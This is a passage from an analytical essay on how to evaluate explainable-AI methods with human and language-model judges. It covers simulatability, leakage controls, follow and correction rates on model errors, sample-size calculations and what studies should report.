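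- choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily solve by itself.

The leakage baseline is probably the most useful of these, because a method that can't beat it has not been shown to convey anything beyond the label. Including more errors makes reliance on the correct labels easier to detect, but the samples behind the 70 percent scores were already half errors. More capable simulators may follow explanations better, but they may also solve more tasks without them. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger, because its simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering.

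### What a simulator can replace

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more modest role for simulators. Its method, SimEvals, trains a separate model on each type of information that participants might receive, such as an input with its LIME explanation. Each model learns to predict the correct answer for the *use case*, the practical question that the explanation should help people answer. For forward simulation, the correct answer is the explained model's output. In another of the paper's tests, it is whether the explained model's training data contained a systematic error. If the use case were labelling reviews, the correct answers would be the ground-truth labels, and SimEvals would measure annotation quality.

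A SimEval tests whether a trained model can use the information to find the answer. Chen and colleagues report that large differences between explanations on this test matched similar differences in people's performance, but they warn that smaller differences may not carry over. They compared some of their results with Hase and Bansal's human study, but this comparison is weak support because that study found few clear differences between methods. They recommend using SimEvals to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace the human test.

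The apartment experiments show why the human test is still necessary. A program could predict the eight-feature pricing model's output exactly from its coefficients, but people who saw those coefficients predicted the output less accurately than any other group did.

A simulator also can't show how often people will accept a model's mistakes, because it only measures how often the language model itself accepts them. Automated tests can still rule out leaky explanations, find errors worth including in a human study and compare far more methods than a human study could.

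Even for these jobs, researchers need to compare the simulator with people on the task they plan to study. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, GPT-3.5's judgements agreed moderately with people's on yes-or-no questions, but barely more than chance on questions about preferred replies.

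## Which metric should a study use, and what may it conclude?

The right metric depends on what people will use the explanation for. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) ask researchers to specify this use before a study begins by naming the unknown fact that matters (such as whether a patient has a disease), the possible actions (such as doing a biopsy or not), the value of each action in each case, and how likely each case is beforehand. The value of the explanation is how much it improves people's decisions. By this standard, simulatability is the right score when the unknown fact is what the model will do, and annotation quality is right when that fact is the correct label, though some purposes need neither.

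### Four purposes

An auditor may need to anticipate how a bank's loan model will treat future applicants. A study for this purpose should ask participants to predict the model's decisions on new or edited applications, and score their answers against its actual decisions. One group should first study examples with explanations, and a comparison group should study the same examples without them. Neither group should see explanations of the test decisions, which could reveal the answers, and the test should include many of the model's errors. If the group with explanations predicts better, researchers may conclude that the explanations help people like the participants predict this model's decisions on similar applications.

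A developer looking for a faulty rule needs to find out something different, such as whether an image classifier relies on snow. The best way to score explanations for this purpose is to plant the fault, so that the researchers know the right answer. Guo and colleagues did this by training two transformers (the type of neural network behind today's language models), one with toxic comments in its training data and one without. The judge had to work out whether a model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations listed up to five features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate patterns.

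The judge was another language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for a person. Five features raised its accuracy by 4 percentage points and a single feature didn't raise it at all, although three features held nearly all the information an ideal judge could use. Human developers might do better or worse. But the design has a clear right answer and includes a model without the fault. The fault-free model is essential because a developer who suspects every model will find every planted fault without being able to tell faulty models from sound ones.

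A study can also measure whether the developer's model improves. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes a study by Bhattacharya and colleagues in which 70 healthcare professionals edited a model's training data and retrained it. Accuracy improved most for those whose dashboard combined facts about the data with explanations of the model. However, a model can also improve because someone removed bad data without finding any faulty rule.

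A team labelling data needs to find the right label, and its most useful controls are the prediction alone and random highlights.

When professionals make decisions with a model's advice, a study needs a score that reflects the cost of their mistakes. In the fraud study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, analysts were most accurate with LIME explanations (83.2 percent) but also lost the largest share of possible revenue (11.6 percent). With only the model's risk score, they were 82.2 percent accurate and lost 8.9 percent. These differences were not significant, so they don't show that LIME causes losses, but they do show that the condition with the highest accuracy can also have the largest losses.

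Time also matters in such jobs. Analysts took an average of 79 seconds per decision without the risk score, 51 seconds with it, and between 58 and 67 seconds when explanations were added. They saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected these figures, and a new study should vary the order.

| Purpose | Question to participants | Scoring key | Essential control | Strongest justified conclusion |
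|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor anticipating a model | "What will the model output for this new input?" | The model's predictions | The same examples without explanations, then a test with many model errors and no leakage | Explanations help people like these predict this model on inputs like these |
| Developer looking for a faulty rule | "Does this model use a faulty rule, and which one?" | A fault the researchers planted or confirmed | Models without the fault, and the same outputs without explanations | Explanations help developers find faults of this kind |
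| Team labelling data | "What is the right label?" | The ground-truth label | The prediction alone, and random highlights | These highlights help annotators label this material correctly |
| Professional with a model's advice | "What do you decide?" | The true outcome, weighted by the cost of mistakes | The same advice without an explanation | In this job, explained advice leads to better decisions than advice alone |

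### Three claims that need different evidence

Papers on explanations often move between three claims: that people understand the model, that they label better, and that they know when the model is wrong. Any one of these can be true when the others are false.

Claiming that people label better requires the least evidence, since a study only has to show a higher P(H = Y) than in a fair comparison group. To claim that people understand the model, a study needs at least a prediction test that participants can't pass by solving the task themselves or reading a leaked answer. Even then, researchers need a further check, such as asking participants to describe the model's rule, before claiming that participants know how the model works.

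Knowing when the model is wrong is a separate ability. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) illustrate it with a two-class model that is right only half the time. If an explanation reveals which kinds of cases the model usually gets right and which it usually gets wrong, people know which answers to accept, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness requires knowing the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

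To test this, researchers should show people the model's answer and check whether they accept it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. The correction rate isn't enough by itself, because in a two-class task a person who rejects every answer corrects all of the errors but also rejects every correct answer.

A doctor may catch a model's mistakes through medical knowledge alone, without knowing how the model works. Conversely, in the apartment experiments, people who could predict the model's price were no better at correcting its mistakes.

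### Reporting a gain in annotation accuracy

Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews shows how easily a real benefit can be mistaken for evidence of transparency. Guo and colleagues reanalysed it and estimated that adding highlights to the model's prediction raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (95 percent interval 7 to 13), while adding randomly placed highlights raised it by 7 points (3 to 10).

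It is roughly true that users became much better at detecting fake reviews with highlights, but a report would overstate the result if it said that highlights made the model transparent or that users understood its reasoning. Participants had to judge the reviews, not predict the model's output, so the experiment can't show that they understood its reasoning. Most of the gain also appeared with random highlights, which contained no reasoning to understand.

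A correct report would be longer: "Highlights raised crowd workers' accuracy by about 10 points when the model's prediction was on screen. Random highlights raised it by about 7, so which words were highlighted may have mattered little. We estimate that workers who saw the real highlights accepted about 74 percent of the model's wrong predictions and 79 percent of its correct ones. We did not test whether workers could predict the model's output."

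Without the two acceptance rates, a reader would probably assume that workers had become better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

### Do human tests reward persuasion?

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, warned of this kind of mistake before most experiments in this field took place. Herman separates *descriptive* explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from *persuasive* ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the reader's knowledge, preferences or limits. People understand and trust a model more readily when it fits their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, an explanation that matches them may score higher in a human test than one that describes the model.

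Publication can make the problem worse. Journals publish the methods that score best with people, and other researchers copy them, so over time the field may come to favour persuasive explanations without anyone intending it.

Herman proposes two remedies. One is to work in two steps, first building the most accurate explanation and then simplifying it. For example, a researcher might fit a decision tree with 40 levels to the model and then cut it to 10. An automated test can check how well the full tree matches the model, and people are needed only to judge the simplified version. The other remedy is to add the reader's expectations to the formula that the explanation method optimises, as a term

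C Σ (y_user − ŷ_expl)²

Here y_user is what the reader expects for an input, ŷ_expl is the output that the explanation implies, and C is how firmly the reader trusts their own judgement, from 0 to 1. The term pulls the explanation towards the reader's view, but openly and by a known amount. Herman admits that measuring what people know is expensive and that any trait left out of the formula will still cause bias.

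The paper reports no experiment, but its definitions have a more serious problem. Herman counts simplification as persuasion, so the 40-level tree is the more transparent explanation even though hardly anyone could follow it, and transparency that nobody can use has little value. Working in two steps partly answers this objection, because researchers can measure how much accuracy the simplification loses, but someone still has to decide how much loss is acceptable.

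Later evidence makes the worry more credible. In *HIVE* (2021), a set of human tests for explanations of image classifiers, participants found 60 percent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) applies Herman's distinction to language models and notes that people often interpret the models' written explanations as persuasive, meant to sound plausible.

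Herman's argument is strong against ratings and against annotation accuracy, which can give an explanation a high score for leading people to the answer they would expect. It is weaker against simulatability on the model's errors, where an explanation that confirms a reader's correct expectations will lead the reader to predict the correct answer instead of the model's wrong one.

### Simulatability as evidence about trust

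Jacovi and colleagues give simulatability a limited but useful role. In their definition, someone trusts a model if they believe it will meet a particular contract, or promise about its behavior, and they have something to lose if it doesn't. The purpose of trust is to anticipate what the model will do. A simulatability test can show whether people can anticipate the model's behavior, but not whether they trust the model or should.

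Jacovi and colleagues call it dangerous to rely on simulatability alone, mainly because it tests participants on one item at a time. Participants might predict every loan decision correctly without noticing that the model rejects one group more often across thousands of applications, or that it exposes private data. They may also predict well from a clue that is missing in other situations.

Jacovi and colleagues also suggest testing whether people's trust in a model depends on its quality. Researchers measure trust, change how good the model is, for instance by damaging it or replacing it with one that is always right, and measure trust again. If trust doesn't change, it had little to do with the model's quality. The test needs a comparison group that sees no explanations, because people may notice from the answers alone that a model has become worse. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that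 methods for checking whether trust is justified are underdeveloped.

Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that people at work rarely need to predict a model's output. That is a good reason not to use simulatability as a substitute for measuring whether explanations improve fraud decisions. It is a weaker objection to Jacovi and colleagues, who offer the test as evidence that people can anticipate the model's behavior, which is what the auditor needs.

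### The case for measuring the real task

Buçinca et al. and Amarasinghe et al. want studies to measure the performance that the explanation is supposed to improve. The fraud study sets out four requirements: the real task with a suitable measure of success, real data, participants who do the job, and enough cases and comparisons to isolate the explanation's effect.

It is hard to meet all four at once. The fraud study itself had only three analysts. According to Suh and colleagues, some human studies have only two or three experts, and many others use students in place of pilots or doctors. Buçinca and colleagues accept that realistic experiments are expensive and may slow the field down. They call for cheaper tests that predict the results of real use, but nobody has yet shown that such a test works across many tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested a compromise in 2017, in which experts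 do a shorter or simpler version of their job.

A null result in a real-task study is also hard to explain. The explanation may have been poor, or people may already have known everything it could tell them. Guo and colleagues address this by running a pilot study in which people decide without explanations, then estimating how much better an ideal decision-maker could do with the same information. When they applied the method to the book and beer reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the explanations added almost nothing to what people's own decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues argue that the lack of benefit was therefore predictable.

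### How many model errors does a study need?

The rates that matter most are also the hardest to measure, because they depend on model errors, which can be rare. If a model is 95 percent accurate, 200 randomly chosen items will contain about 10 errors, and could easily contain 6 or 14. With only 10 independent answers on errors, a follow rate near 50 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about plus or minus 31 points, so the estimate is almost useless.

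The usual formula for the number of answers needed is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected rate and d is the margin. For a rate near 50 percent and a margin of 10 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 answers. To collect 96 different errors from this model by random sampling, researchers would need about 1,900 items with known labels. Comparing two groups takes more. With 96 answers in each, the difference between their follow rates has a margin of 14 points, and reducing that to 10 requires about 192 per group.

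The formula assumes independent answers, but most studies collect several from each participant. A trusting person will follow many errors and a sceptical one few, so ten answers from one person contain less information than single answers from ten people. A standard correction multiplies n by

1 + (k − 1)ρ

where k is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. If each participant judges ten errors and ρ is 0.1, the study needs 182 answers instead of 96. If ρ is 0.3, it needs about 355.

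More participants can't fully make up for a small set of errors, because the share of people fooled can range from almost no one to nearly everyone, depending on the error. Suppose the follow rate has a standard deviation of 30 points across errors. An average over 10 errors then estimates the rate for the model's errors in general with a margin of error of about 19 points, however many people judge them.

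Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment shows that a modest study can collect enough answers on the AI's errors. Their simulated AI made six errors in 24 questions, three with each kind of explanation, so the 65 participants who saw explanations gave 195 answers on errors for each kind. If these answers were independent, each correction rate would have a margin of about 7 points, small enough to make the difference between 63 and 48 percent believable. A study of a 95 percent accurate model would have to select errors deliberately to collect as many such answers, and then reweight its totals to describe ordinary use.

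### What should a paper report?

Because the gap between the two scores depends only on the model's errors and how people respond to them, a few figures are enough for readers to check most claims. A paper should give:

- both scores, calculated from the same answers and for every condition;
- the model's accuracy on the sampled items and, if the researchers selected items, its accuracy in ordinary use;
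- the follow rate and the correction rate on errors, with margins of error that allow for repeated answers;
- the number of different errors, the number of participants and the number of answers per person;
- the exact question, and whether participants could see the prediction or the explanation when they answered.

If the study asked participants only for the right label, the paper should call their match with the model agreement, not simulatability.

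Guidance published in 2025 mostly supports fuller reporting of this kind. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of user studies, found unspecified measures, unclear procedures and missing participant details, and recommends standard reporting guidelines. *Transparent AI* (2025) recommends reporting negative results and confidence intervals, and using several metrics instead of one. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) distinguishes between task performance, knowing when to trust a model, and self-reported understanding. It cites a survey that attributes inconsistent findings mainly to differences in how studies evaluate explanations. None of these recommendations specifically covers follow and correction rates.

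Researchers agree less on whether a result describes an explanation method in general or only the situation in which it was tested. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) proposes a standard card that describes each method and lists its scores, so that users and regulators can compare methods. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) argues that an explanation's success depends on the user, the context and the model, and bases its advice about what to measure on the system and its users. A card could account for this by listing the task, participants and model next to each human score. A single simulatability score for LIME would be misleading because its results vary so much between studies.

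Recent work also disagrees about whether simulatability measures an explanation's usefulness. Kenny and colleagues do not include predicting the model among their five purposes for explanations, which are improving a model, teaching people something, helping them rely on a model appropriately, recommending actions, and keeping users engaged. Guo and colleagues group the ability to predict outputs with abstract properties that researchers measure instead of asking what an explanation is for. By contrast, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses simulatability to measure how useful a language model's own explanations are, with both human users and language models as judges.

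The auditor's case largely settles this disagreement. Kenny and colleagues say their list may be incomplete, and Guo and colleagues' framework covers any decision that depends on an uncertain fact with a known answer. For someone who has to approve, insure or supervise a model, what the model will do next is such a fact. It usually isn't for someone labelling film reviews, so a study of that work has no reason to make simulatability its main result.
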